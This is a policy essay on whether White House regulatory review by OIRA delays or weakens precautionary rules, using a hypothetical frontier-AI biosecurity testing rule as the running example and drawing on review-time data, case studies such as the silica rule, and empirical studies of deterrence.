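# Does Centralized Regulatory Review Weaken Precautionary Rules for Frontier AI?

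## How central review works and what it would mean to weaken a rule

In central review, an office outside an agency examines the agency's draft rule and can delay it, return it or press for changes before the agency issues it. In the United States, that office is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). It is a unit of about 58 people in the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025). Supporters value central review as a check on agencies that pursue one goal and overlook the costs. Critics say it delays and weakens rules meant to protect health, safety and the environment. Safety rules for the most capable AI models would be hard for any reviewer to assess, because the most worrying harms are severe, have few or no precedents, and have no agreed probability.

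Federal agencies now write far more binding law than Congress does. In 2025 they issued 2,441 rules while Congress passed 68 laws, according to the *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. Whoever can delay or rewrite the more important drafts therefore influences much of new federal law.

### Rules, agencies and an AI example

Executive Order 12866, *Regulatory Planning and Review*, the 1993 White House order that still governs review, defines a federal rule roughly as an agency's general statement about future conduct that the agency means to have the force of law. Nearly any federal department, bureau or commission counts as an agency for this purpose. A standard that every license applicant must meet is a rule, but a decision on one company's license is not. The order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs functions,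 except procurement rules and rules on importing or exporting non-defense goods. Pentagon rules on the military's own use of AI would therefore probably be exempt from review, but a limit on exporting commercial AI chips probably would not.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the category changes as better models arrive. A precautionary rule requires safeguards against a serious harm before anyone has established how likely the harm is or how it would happen.

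Suppose Congress had given the Commerce Department power to regulate frontier AI, and the department drafted a precautionary rule. The rule would bar developers from releasing any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power until an outside laboratory had tested whether the model gives real help in making a biological weapon, and the department had held the results for 30 days. It is precautionary because nobody has a series of past attacks from which to estimate how often such help would lead to one.

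### From draft to courtroom

The department would first put the rule on a list of planned actions and say whether it considers the rule "significant", since OIRA reviews only significant ones. A rule qualifies if it may do any of the following:

- have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or materially harm a sector, competition, jobs, the environment, public health and the like;
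- clash with what another agency is doing or plans to do;
- significantly change what benefit, grant, fee or loan programs cost the government, or what their recipients are entitled to or owe;
- raise novel legal or policy issues.

OIRA has ten working days to overrule an agency that labels its rule "not significant". The testing rule might well cost less than $100 million a year, given how few companies train such models, but its novelty would be hard to deny. Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, widened the novelty test a little for the agencies that came under review in 2025. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), he read the test to include the concerns behind the "major questions doctrine", under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency settles a matter of great economic or political weight.

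Every significant rule goes to OIRA with its text, an explanation of why the country needs it, and an assessment of costs and benefits. A rule that meets the economic test needs a fuller analysis, with both sides in numbers as far as feasible and the same treatment for plausible alternatives. (The order does recognize that some benefits are difficult to quantify and yet essential to consider. How analysts handle those is a subject of its own.)

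An OIRA desk officer then circulates the package to other interested agencies and White House offices. OIRA passes their comments to the department, the department revises, and the exchange repeats until OIRA closes the review. Outsiders, including the companies the rule would bind, can ask for a meeting during the review. Officials at these meetings listen but do not reveal the draft's status. OIRA publishes the date, the subject and the names of those present.

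OIRA has 90 calendar days to review a proposed or final rule. The limit drops to 45 days if it has already reviewed the same information and nothing material has changed, and to ten working days for preliminary documents such as a notice of inquiry. The OMB director can extend a review once, by at most 30 days. The agency head can also request an extension, whose length the order does not limit. Because the President appoints most agency heads, such a request is not always good evidence that the agency wanted more time.

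Clark lists five ways a review can end: concluded without change, concluded with change, improperly submitted, returned for reconsideration, and withdrawn. A return requires a letter of explanation. Clark gives broad grounds for a return: the agency's analysis may be inadequate or may not justify the standard, or the draft may conflict with the order's principles, with another order or statute, or with the President's policies and priorities. An agency head who objects can take the dispute to the President, as can the OMB director or the head of another agency with a significant interest. The Vice President then has 60 days to develop a recommendation.

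It should be clearer what happens if OIRA runs out of time. Under the 1993 text, an agency may publish a rule if the review period expires and OIRA has not returned the rule. Clark's guidance for the newly covered agencies is stricter, allowing publication "only after OIRA has concluded its review", and he acknowledges that some reviews run past 90 days. An agency that relied on the 1993 text to publish before OIRA finished would come into conflict with the office that oversees its budget.

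After the review, the department publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes public comments, in most cases for at least 60 days. It then revises the rule and sends the final version to OIRA for a second review under the same limits. Two full reviews and a 60-day comment period take 240 days, or 300 if the OMB director extends both reviews, not counting the time the department needs to write the rule and answer the comments. In an emergency or under a legal deadline, an agency can notify OIRA and follow the procedure as far as practicable.

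A developer could then sue. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so judges cannot strike down a rule just because its review was skipped or sloppy. But the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets them set aside rules that are "arbitrary and capricious", and they increasingly look for a comparison of costs and benefits when they apply that test. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) trace this trend through *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a regulation doing significantly more harm than good is not "appropriate". They expect the trend to speed up because of *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Congress can also cancel a rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, after which the agency may not reissue it in substantially the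 same form without new legislation. President Trump had signed 22 such resolutions in his second term by February 4, 2026.

John Graham ran OIRA from 2001 to 2006 and Paul Noe was his counselor, and they acknowledge that this may bias them. Their point about courts still deserves weight. If review narrows the testing rule but helps it survive in court, the public may end up safer than under a broad rule that a court strikes down. Comparing only the rule's text before and after review would miss that possibility.

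### Fifty years of review, and the changes of 2025

Richard Nixon started central review in 1971, when agencies began sending significant environmental, consumer and safety rules to OMB, which circulated them for comment. Gerald Ford added inflation impact statements in 1974, and in 1978 Jimmy Carter required an economic analysis of rules with a $100 million impact. Congress created OIRA in 1980, mainly to cut paperwork. The big change came in February 1981, when Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 required agencies to send draft rules to OMB before publication and to regulate only where benefits outweighed costs. His administration gave the work to OIRA. Earlier reviewers had mostly offered advice, on the public record, during the comment period. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* (2011), OIRA worked before publication, could hold a rule until the agency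 had answered its concerns, and did not have to disclose its comments. Bill Clinton's 1993 order kept the structure, added time limits for returns and disclosure duties, and changed the test so that benefits must "justify" costs, which leaves more room for effects without a price. Every later president has kept that test. Joe Biden raised the $100 million threshold to $200 million in April 2023, and Donald Trump rescinded the change in January 2025. Richard Revesz, who led OIRA under Biden, traces the practice back to Franklin Roosevelt and Lyndon Johnson. Graham and Noe reply that those two presidents applied cost-benefit analysis to public spending such as dams, never to the regulation of business, and they seem to be right on the evidence they present.

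Two orders from early 2025 changed which rules are reviewed and what it takes to issue one. Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025) extended review to the independent regulatory agencies, which Congress had partly insulated from the President, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its regulation of banks. The order also lets OMB adjust these agencies' spending to fit the President's priorities, and it makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General binding on their staff. An independent commission that wanted to require testing of AI models would thus need OIRA's clearance, and it would be in a weaker position in a dispute than it was in 2024. Clark told the newly covered agencies to comply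 by April 21, 2025, and to submit guidance documents as well as rules, so they could not avoid review by publishing advice instead.

Executive Order 14192, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), requires an agency to identify at least ten existing rules to eliminate for each new one it issues. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) includes guidance in the count and adds that the total cost of new rules in fiscal year 2025, net of repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Institutes “10-to-1” Deregulation Rule* explains that OMB sets each agency's cost allowance for later years.

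If the testing rule cost developers $50 million a year, the Commerce Department would need to name ten rules to repeal and, unless its allowance had room to spare, find $50 million in savings among them. The requirement would be the same whether the testing rule prevented one death a century or a million, because benefits are not counted. That is why the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that ten-for-one has in effect replaced the benefit-cost test for new rules. This slightly overstates the change, since Executive Order 12866 still applies and a new rule has to pass both tests. The left-leaning Center for Progressive Reform argues that a cost allowance also gives the OMB director control over an agency's whole agenda, which can stop a rule before anyone has drafted it.

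Neither order appears to have changed since. Graham and Noe, writing in March 2026, describe Executive Order 12866 as retained and extended to the independent agencies. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) list for May 21 still uses the $100 million threshold, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) was still assessing the ten-for-one program at midyear. Practice has changed more than the text of the orders. The institute found that the administration published its spring 2025 agenda of planned rules months late and then skipped the next two editions, which made it hard for outsiders to see what agencies were preparing. In July 2026, OIRA released a plan with 702 deregulatory actions, up from 482 a year earlier, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*.

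The current administration also makes review easier for repeals than for new rules. Clark says that OIRA tries to be quick with every review, "particularly as to rules that are deregulatory in nature". The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that in October 2025 he encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of impact analyses. On paper, however, the 1993 procedure treats a new safeguard and the removal of an old one alike, and OIRA can even send a "prompt letter" that urges an agency to take up a neglected problem.

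### Five things that can happen to a rule

People who complain that review weakens rules may have quite different events in mind, and the evidence for one is not evidence for another. With the testing rule as the example:

- **Delay.** OIRA holds the draft for a year and then clears it word for word. The rule is as strict as before, but developers have released a year's worth of models without the test.
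- **Rejection.** OIRA returns the draft, or the department withdraws it, perhaps under pressure. The log shows which of the two happened and not who wanted it.
- **Dilution.** The rule comes out lower in what it requires, whom it covers or how the department enforces it. Developers might test their own models, the computing threshold might rise until only one company is above it, or a fine might become a warning letter.
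- **Deterrence.** The department expects trouble and writes a weaker draft, or no draft. OIRA's records show nothing at all.
- **Correction.** The draft was bad and review improves it. Suppose the department had required a test that cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and a scientist at another agency noticed.

Correction is the hardest category because it can look just like dilution from outside. In both, review makes a requirement lighter. Graham and Noe argue that correction is common enough to pay for OIRA many times over. Agencies devoted to one mission can develop what Stephen Breyer, before he joined the Supreme Court, called "tunnel vision", and an office that sees every agency's rules can supply the wider view. Graham and Noe calculate that if review gave a single $1 billion rule 10% more benefits or 10% lower costs, the $100 million gain would cover OIRA's annual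 budget ten times. The Congressional Research Service puts that budget at about $16 million for 2025, so the gain would cover it about six times. Either way, OIRA would have to achieve little to justify its budget, but the calculation does not show that it achieves even that.

For an ordinary rule, an analyst can try to distinguish correcting it from weakening it by asking whether the change saved more than it gave up. If the department drops a $10 million reporting duty that prevented $1 million of harm, it has corrected the rule. If it drops outside testing of AI models, accountants can estimate the money saved, but nobody can estimate how much risk the testing would have prevented. Reasonable people can disagree about that risk, and those who do will also disagree about whether dropping the testing corrected the rule or weakened it.

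Showing that review weakens rules *systematically* takes more than a collection of bad cases. Across all reviewed rules, the changes that weaken must outweigh those that strengthen. The count has to include repeals, since delaying a repeal leaves a safeguard in place. The claim also requires knowing what share of all rules review weakens, and therefore roughly how many rules never reached OIRA.

To say that central review weakened a rule, one must also show that the review caused the change. A President who promised lighter regulation appoints both the secretary of commerce and the head of OIRA, so rules may get weaker under that President even without central review. Agencies also weaken or withdraw rules for reasons unrelated to OIRA. After Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress in November 2024, outgoing officials withdrew some proposed rules that, on Graham and Noe's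 account, might have met formidable challenges in court or in Congress. A researcher who attributed every withdrawal to central review would mistakenly include these.

### Why the agency's draft is a poor baseline

The natural way to measure dilution is to compare the draft that the agency sent to OIRA with the final rule, but this misses any weakening the agency did before sending the draft because it expected OIRA's review.

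Suppose strictness could be measured in units and an agency wants a rule of 100. It expects from experience that OIRA will cut any draft by 20%, so it submits 125, OIRA cuts 25, and the agency issues the rule it wanted. A researcher who compared the draft with the final rule would report 20% dilution, even though review had no effect on the final rule. A second agency also wants 100 but fears that OIRA will reject anything ambitious, so it submits 60, which OIRA clears unchanged. The researcher would report no dilution, even though review made the rule 40% weaker than the agency wanted.

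| | Agency wants | Agency submits | Agency issues | Measured dilution | Real effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency pads its draft | 100 | 125 | 100 | 20% | none |
| Agency fears rejection | 100 | 60 | 60 | none | 40% weaker |
| Agency pads, OIRA cuts only 5% | 100 | 125 | 118.75 | 5% | 18.75% stronger |

The last row shows that measured dilution can even have the wrong sign. Let $k$ be the submitted draft as a fraction of what the agency wanted, and $m$ the measured dilution. The real weakening is then $1 - k(1 - m)$, which equals $m$ only when $k$ is 1, meaning the agency submits exactly the rule it wants. Researchers can observe $m$ but seldom $k$, and a larger sample does not correct the error unless padding and timidity happen to cancel out. They don't cancel out in the first two rows, where the measured dilution averages 10% and the real weakening averages 20%.

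These numbers are invented, and there is no unit for measuring how strict a real rule is. One round of edits to the testing rule might raise the computing threshold, shorten the waiting period and increase the fine, and somebody would have to decide whether the result was weaker. The rule the agency privately wants can also differ from the best rule. If the best rule is 80, an agency that wants 100 and gets 80 has had its rule weakened by a fifth, to the public's benefit.

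The public record is also less complete than the 1993 order suggests. The order requires the agency to identify the changes made at OIRA's suggestion, and it requires OIRA to afterwards release all documents the two exchanged. Clark treats most of those exchanges as confidential. After publication, he offers to release on request the draft the agency first submitted and the written correspondence between senior officials. He also encourages agencies to talk to their desk officer before they submit anything, and OIRA has long done this kind of informal review. The reviewer may therefore have shaped the "original" draft before it enters the record. If so, comparing that draft with the published rule understates how much review weakened the rule.

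Researchers can still study whether review weakens rules by looking for drafts that predate any contact with OIRA, interviewing the officials who wrote them, or comparing agencies before and after they came under review, which the 2025 change in principle allows. But the percentage of rules "concluded with change" is, by itself, very weak evidence either way.

### The claim, premise by premise

The argument that central review endangers frontier AI rules, and that a new White House power to override them would too, depends on five premises.

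1. *Review changes rules.* This fails if drafts mostly come out as they went in, or if agencies would have made the same changes anyway after hearing from the public and their own lawyers.
2. *The changes mostly weaken rules.* Corrections have to come out of the count here, and so do changes that make a rule stricter. Delay, rejection and deterrence belong in it, although an edit-by-edit comparison misses them.
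3. *Rules against hard-to-quantify risks fare worse than others.* A hard-to-quantify risk is one whose probability, size or money value nobody can estimate with accepted data. The premise needs a comparison with rules whose benefits are easy to count. Stories about the failure of one disaster rule or another will not establish it.
4. *Frontier AI rules share the features that do the damage.* They resemble earlier disaster rules in having little history to draw on. They may differ in how few companies they burden, and in how much the President's security advisers care about them.
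5. *An override power would work the same way.* Reviewers edit a draft before it binds anyone. A waiver lifts a finished rule, perhaps for one company at a time, so what happens in review is at best indirect evidence about it.

If premises 1 and 2 are true and premise 3 is false, OIRA poses no greater risk to frontier AI rules than to rules on truck brakes. Premise 5 could be true even if OIRA had never weakened a rule.

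## Delay, rejection and rules that are never proposed

For most of its history, OIRA has finished reviews well within the 90 days that the 1993 order allows. Reviews took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, according to *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. The average then rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013. The number of reviews that ran past 90 days rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*, which draws on a study of the delays that the Conference commissioned from Curtis Copeland. Long delays seem to come in episodes, and this is the one researchers know best.

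### Why reviews slowed down

Copeland interviewed senior officials from 11 agencies and departments, who spoke anonymously. Some said people in the White House did not want costly or controversial rules to come out in an election year. Others said agencies and White House offices were taking longer to comment on each other's drafts, or that OIRA was reluctant to send return letters, so a draft it disliked could remain under review. Some of these officials, and several former OIRA officials, also blamed the delays on a shrinking staff.

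The election-year explanation has some outside support. The Society of Environmental Journalists quotes a 2013 *Washington Post* article in which current and former officials described instructions to hold proposals back for up to a year so that none would appear before the 2012 election. OIRA counts review time only from when an agency submits a draft, so the official averages leave out delays before submission.

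*Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower, 2016) tested whether staffing helps explain delay, using more than 22,000 reviewed regulations. Politics affected the length of reviews, but reviews also took longer when OIRA was understaffed and overworked. These limits made it harder for presidents to speed up the rules they cared about most, so some delay isn't caused by hostility to a rule. OIRA's staff ceiling was 90 in 1981 and 47 in 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service. It now has about 58 staff, and since 2025 it has also had to review the independent commissions' rules.

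Workload alone probably does not explain the slow reviews of 2012 and 2013. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) lists 740 completed reviews in 2011, with an average of 58 days, and only 418 in 2013, with an average of 137. Slower reviews could have lowered the 2013 count by leaving more drafts pending, but the backlog was not very large. *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center, 2014) puts it at 141 drafts in June 2013, which OIRA would have cleared in about ten weeks at its 2011 pace.

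Averages like these also lag behind events. A review enters the average only when it ends, so an office that clears old drafts looks slower while it is catching up. Nearly 30% of the reviews that OIRA completed in the first half of 2013 had taken more than six months, but only 10% of the drafts that agencies submitted between September 2012 and February 2013 took that long. By March 2014 the number of pending drafts had fallen to 105, but 14 of them had waited more than two years. One of those, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposal to make companies report on nanoscale materials, had waited more than three. It may be the closest parallel in these figures to a frontier AI rule, since it would have required information from the makers of a new technology while its dangers were still unclear. However, it is a single case, and the record does not show why it waited so long.

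The Center for Progressive Reform's *Behind Closed Doors at the White House* (2011) covers 501 completed reviews between October 2001 and June 2011 in which outside parties met OIRA officials. Of these, 59 (12%) lasted longer than 120 days, the most the order allows without a request from the agency head, and 22 lasted longer than 180. Lobbyists ask for meetings on rules they want to contest, so the share of all reviews that ran late was probably lower. These 501 reviews are more useful for frontier AI, because developers would almost certainly ask for meetings.

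Even a slow review is usually a small part of the time it takes to make a rule. For economically significant rules, roughly those with an annual effect of $100 million or more, OIRA's review took 3% to 9% of the total time, averaging 5.8%, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). These figures leave out informal review before submission, which Copeland's interviewees said could last for months or even years, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount.

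### The silica rule

Workers who cut stone or concrete breathe in silica dust, which can cause silicosis, an incurable and sometimes fatal lung disease. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) drafted a stricter limit on exposure and predicted that it would save 700 lives and prevent 1,600 new cases of silicosis a year. Industry groups objected that the costs far outweighed the benefits, and when OSHA continued with the rule, they took their objections to OIRA. According to an account on the site of the Society of Environmental Journalists, OIRA began its review in February 2011 and took two and a half years. OSHA published the proposal in September 2013 and the final rule in March 2016.

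The review took two and a half years, about 2.2 years longer than the 120 days the order allows. If the overrun delayed the whole process by the same amount, it led to about 1,500 deaths at OSHA's predicted rate, spread over decades because silica kills slowly. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that OSHA's prediction was right and that OSHA would have used the time well. Legal Planet notes that OSHA's rules have especially long delays anyway.

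It is less clear who was responsible. The *Post* article listed silica among the rules that stalled because of the election, which would make the delay a White House decision carried out through OIRA. Sunstein (2013), who headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, during much of the silica review, argues that people wrongly think review reflects almost only OIRA's views, when other agencies and White House offices play a large part in it. Outsiders could not easily check, because OIRA disclosed the names of only its two most senior officials and did not answer requests for the backgrounds of the rest, according to ProPublica.

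Silica was also a familiar hazard, known to kill people. OSHA could quantify the benefits of its rule, and the draft was still held up for two and a half years. The case is good evidence that review can delay a safety rule for a long time, but it does not support the claim that rules against hard-to-quantify risks fare worse than others. If anything, it suggests that better numbers would not have protected an AI rule from a White House that wanted to delay it.

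### Review times in 2025 and 2026

After 2013 the average review time fell again, to between 59 and 81 days in every year from 2016 to 2025. For 2025, Crews gives 78 days across 449 reviews, down from 81 days across 554 reviews in 2024. Economically significant drafts took 40 days on average in 2025, and all the others took 89.

The change of president partly explains that gap. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* shows 100 reviews ending in January 2025, none of them labeled "economically significant", and 71 of those ended because agencies withdrew their drafts. The slower group therefore includes many withdrawn Biden-era drafts, while the faster group consists of drafts that cleared review from April onward, under Trump. In 2022, the last full year with the same label, reviews of economically significant drafts took 75 days. Such drafts now move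 nearly twice as fast, but the label covers Medicare's yearly payment rules as well as major repeals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement went to deregulation.

OMB has had a separate, faster procedure for deregulation since October 21, 2025. In a memorandum, Clark limited review to 28 days for repeals that rest on a factual record and 14 days for repeals of rules that the administration considers plainly unlawful. The GW Regulatory Studies Center compares these limits with the usual maximum of 120 days. *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*, from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explains that the deadlines are presumptive and that the memo does not have the force of law. The newsletter Regulation Writers quotes a passage that allows OIRA to take longer.

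No published average of review times separates repeals from new requirements, but OIRA lists the drafts it is reviewing and the date each one arrived. The table shows how long some of them had waited by May 21, 2026, grouped by what their titles suggest they would do.

| Draft on OIRA's list | Apparent direction | Received | Days waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescission of a rule on job services for parents who owe child support | Repeal | December 19, 2025 | 153 |
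| Streamlining of the 911 grant program | Lighter | January 12, 2026 | 129 |
| Repeal of protections for roadless forest areas | Repeal | March 6, 2026 | 76 |
| Rescission of the definition of "harm" to endangered species | Repeal | April 3, 2026 | 48 |
| Proof of identity and income checks in the program for unaccompanied children | Stricter | September 19, 2025 | 244 |
| Additional export restrictions on Sudan over chemical and biological weapons | Stricter | March 19, 2026 | 63 |

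All four of the lighter drafts had been under review for more than 28 days, and two for more than 120. The Sudan draft was still pending on a later list from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. That list includes a draft received on June 17, so the Sudan draft's review lasted at least 90 days. These six drafts cannot show which group waits longer on average. A list of pending drafts also makes review look slower than it is, because a draft that clears in ten days is rarely on the list when someone checks.

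Sorting the drafts correctly would also be difficult. OIRA reported 129 deregulatory actions for every new regulation in the administration's first eight months, according to Government Executive (2026). Analysts at George Washington University concluded that OIRA had "gamed its methodology" to reach that ratio. A comparison that relied on OIRA's own labels would have the same problem.

New safeguards and repeals are treated differently on paper, but whether they wait equally long in practice is an open question. The administration has clearly missed its own deadline for some repeals. Bolton and colleagues' finding about capacity would lead one to expect this, because a President can order fast reviews but the same small staff has to do them. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda* describes agencies missing the administration's other deadlines for deregulation.

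### Returns and withdrawals

OIRA rarely formally rejects a draft. The table combines yearly rates from the Congressional Research Service with Crews' totals for 1994 to 2010, and uses Ballotpedia's monthly counts from 2017 on. It leaves out January 2017, January 2021 and January 2025, the months when a new President took office.

| Period | Reviews | Returned | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1994–2000 | 4,119 | 0.2% | 4.3% |
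| George W. Bush, 2001 | 700 | 2.6% | 22.0% |
| George W. Bush, 2002–2008 | 4,483 | 0.3% | 6.2% |
| Obama, 2009 | 595 | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| Obama, 2010 | 690 | 0% | 5.7% |
| Trump, February 2017–December 2020 | 1,656 | 0% | 5.6% |
| Biden, February 2021–December 2024 | 1,984 | 0% | 4.2% |
| Trump, February 2025–January 2026 | 401 | 0% | 4.7% |

Withdrawals jump when a new president takes office. In January 2021, agencies withdrew 67 of the 132 drafts whose reviews ended that month. New presidents usually tell agencies to withdraw unfinished rules, as Bush's chief of staff did in 2001, and they could do this even if central review didn't exist. At other times, agencies withdraw between 4% and 6% of drafts, whichever party is in power.

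Clinton's OIRA returned seven drafts to agencies in seven years, and its heads regarded a return as a failure of cooperation between colleagues. John Graham, who took over in July 2001, called the return letter his office's "ultimate weapon" and used it 21 times in eight months. The Transportation Department received eight returns in 2001 and 2002, the Social Security Administration five and the Department of Veterans Affairs four. The letters mostly criticized the agencies' analysis, for example for not considering all reasonable alternatives. OIRA returned only seven more drafts from March 2002 to January 2008, and none in about 4,360 reviews between January 2017 and January 2026.

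Researchers need to check the codes in OIRA's log against the files. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, did this in 2003 for nine returns and five withdrawals at health, safety and environmental agencies. Two of the nine returns were for improper submission. The other seven concerned the agency's analysis or poor coordination between agencies, and five of them went to the Federal Aviation Administration. Only one of the five withdrawals was at OIRA's suggestion, and the rest were on the agency's own initiative or by mutual agreement. Five cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but they are a reason not to count every withdrawal as a hidden rejection.

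Some withdrawals look like hidden rejections. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Transparency Withdrawn* reports that on September 6, 2013, the EPA withdrew two drafts that had been at OIRA for 1,214 and 620 days. One would have limited chemical companies' power to keep health and safety data confidential. Withdrawing an overdue draft removes it from the list of pending reviews and, as the Center points out, spares the White House from explaining what was wrong with it. At the end of June 2013, 38 reviews had been open for more than a year, and the Administrative Conference welcomed the fact that OIRA had completed 14 of them by mid-September. Those 14 include the two EPA drafts unless the Conference excluded withdrawals from its count. Agencies told the General Accounting Office that OIRA sometimes asks them to withdraw a draft and resubmit it, which restarts the review period.

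The best-known return of the Obama years was the EPA's draft rule to lower the limit on ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog, from 75 parts per billion to 70. Sunstein returned it on September 2, 2011, and wrote that the President had instructed him to do so. He argued that the EPA would have to revisit the standard in 2013 anyway, with newer science. The EPA adopted the limit of 70 parts per billion in October 2015, so the rejection delayed it by about four years.

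The ozone case is weaker evidence against central review than it first appears. Steinzor (2012) proposes ending White House review of individual rules, and argues that presidents have enough control through the people they appoint to run agencies. If they do, abolishing review would not have saved the ozone draft, because Barack Obama could have given the same instruction directly to Lisa Jackson, whom he had appointed to head the EPA.

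A return rate of zero can mean that the reviewer is very lenient or that agencies withhold rules they expect it to reject. Suppose an agency has ideas for 20 rules, and a strict OIRA would reject five of them. If the agency can tell which five, it submits only the other 15, and OIRA returns none. A lenient OIRA would also return none, but the agency would submit all 20. Returns occur when agencies misjudge what the reviewer will accept, which they are most likely to do just after a new reviewer has changed the standard.

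Graham's record fits this account well. In early 2002 he said he wanted to give agencies an incentive to come to OIRA early, and that those that waited until the last minute were "rolling the dice". OIRA officials later attributed the drop in returns to better submissions. Deterrence and better submissions probably both explain the drop to some degree, and the return rate cannot separate them. Counting the rules that agencies start could help, since agencies deterred by a strict reviewer should start fewer.

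### Rules that agencies never start

Acs and Cameron, in *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect* (2013), made such a count. They studied 18 agencies that were subject to review and seven independent commissions that were then exempt, from 1995 to 2010. For each two-year Congress they counted the new rules that each agency put on its published agenda. They also calculated an audit rate, the share of the agency's major rules that OIRA reviewed at least once. In simplified form, they estimated

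$$\text{new rules} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{audit rate} + \text{other influences}$$

once for economically significant rules and once for smaller ones. The other influences included the President's party, control of Congress and the agency's past output. If review deters agencies, $\beta_1$ should be negative for economically significant rules. If agencies avoid review by splitting one large rule into several small ones, it should also be positive for the smaller rules.

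Appointments were the main difficulty, because the President picks both the head of OIRA and the agency heads. The commissions offered a way to separate the influence of appointments from that of OIRA review, because the President appoints their members but OIRA did not review their rules. Acs and Cameron first predicted each agency's audit rate from whether it was exempt from review and other factors, then used the prediction in place of the actual rate. This works only if appointees have the same influence in commissions as in ordinary agencies. That assumption is debatable because commissioners serve fixed terms and a new President replaces them slowly.

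Acs and Cameron found no evidence of deterrence. The Bush administration clearly singled out liberal-leaning agencies such as the EPA for review, but these agencies started as many economically significant rules as before. If agencies were avoiding review, they would start more small rules and fewer large ones. Heavily reviewed agencies did start more small rules, but there was no clear drop in large ones. Agencies started fewer small rules under Republican presidents, which Acs and Cameron attribute to appointments.

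For large rules, the data are compatible with strong deterrence, no deterrence or the opposite effect, because the main estimate of $\beta_1$ was negative (−1.83) but had a standard error of 2.05. The estimate stayed negative when Acs and Cameron left out rules with legal deadlines (−3.07) and when they compared only agencies that write few rules (−2.34), but these estimates were also too imprecise to count as findings. When they used the audit rate from the previous Congress instead, two of the three estimates were positive.

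A count of rules also cannot show whether agencies weakened them. Acs and Cameron point out that a $500 million rule and a $300 million rule each count as one economically significant rule, so an agency could weaken every draft by 40% out of fear without changing their figures. They excluded the Department of Homeland Security, because its organization changed too much during the period, and agencies that seldom issue major rules. Their study therefore provides little evidence about security rules, or about an office writing its first AI rule.

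However, the Congressional Research Service reports, based on testimony from officials, that some agencies leave certain provisions out of their proposals because they expect OIRA to object. This may be consistent with Acs and Cameron's findings, since an agency can drop a provision and still issue the rule. Agencies could quite plausibly do the same with frontier AI rules. For example, the Commerce Department might propose a testing rule on schedule but leave out the 30-day hold before release. Nobody has measured how common such omissions are.

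Agencies can also try to protect a rule from review. Jennifer Nou's *Agency Self-Insulation under Presidential Review* (2013) is the main theoretical account of how. As Acs and Cameron describe the idea, agencies make review harder for the White House or move their policymaking to where review does not reach. They may understate a rule's cost or break it into smaller rules. They may also submit many rules in an administration's last days, when OIRA is too distracted to examine each one. Nou's work explains why an agency would do these things and which tools it has, but a theory of incentives cannot establish how often agencies use them.

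Some of this would be hard to prove even with good data. In April 2024, OIRA completed 99 reviews, more than twice the monthly average for that year. The likelier reason is that agencies wanted to finish early enough to protect their rules from the next Congress, which can use the Congressional Review Act only against recent rules, but they could also have been trying to overwhelm the reviewers. The extension of review in 2025 also removed some of the ways agencies could avoid review, along with the exempt group on which Acs and Cameron's comparison depended.

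### What a 120-day review would mean for an AI rule

Suppose the Commerce Department submits its testing rule and OIRA takes the full 120 days, 90 plus one extension. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026 it put the growth of the best score at about 14 points a year. During the review, then, the best models would gain about

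$$14 \times \frac{120}{365} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

or a third of a year's progress. At the 2025 average of 78 days, the gain would be 3 points. A wait as long as silica's would cost 35 points, if the trend held for that long. A repeal that cleared in 28 days would lose only about 1.

The 4.6 points are most harmful when the rule contains a fixed technical threshold. The testing rule applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computing power, so by the end of the review some models below the threshold may be as capable as those the department meant to cover. A fixed test can also become outdated. If the rule names a particular set of biology questions, and nearly every new model can answer them four months later, the test no longer separates the dangerous models from the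 rest.

A threshold on the capability index itself would have the opposite problem, becoming broader over time than the department intended. If the rule covers every model that scores above today's best, then after 4.6 points of progress it covers the new leaders and, before long, cheaper models from smaller companies. A reviewer could then reasonably ask for a higher threshold.

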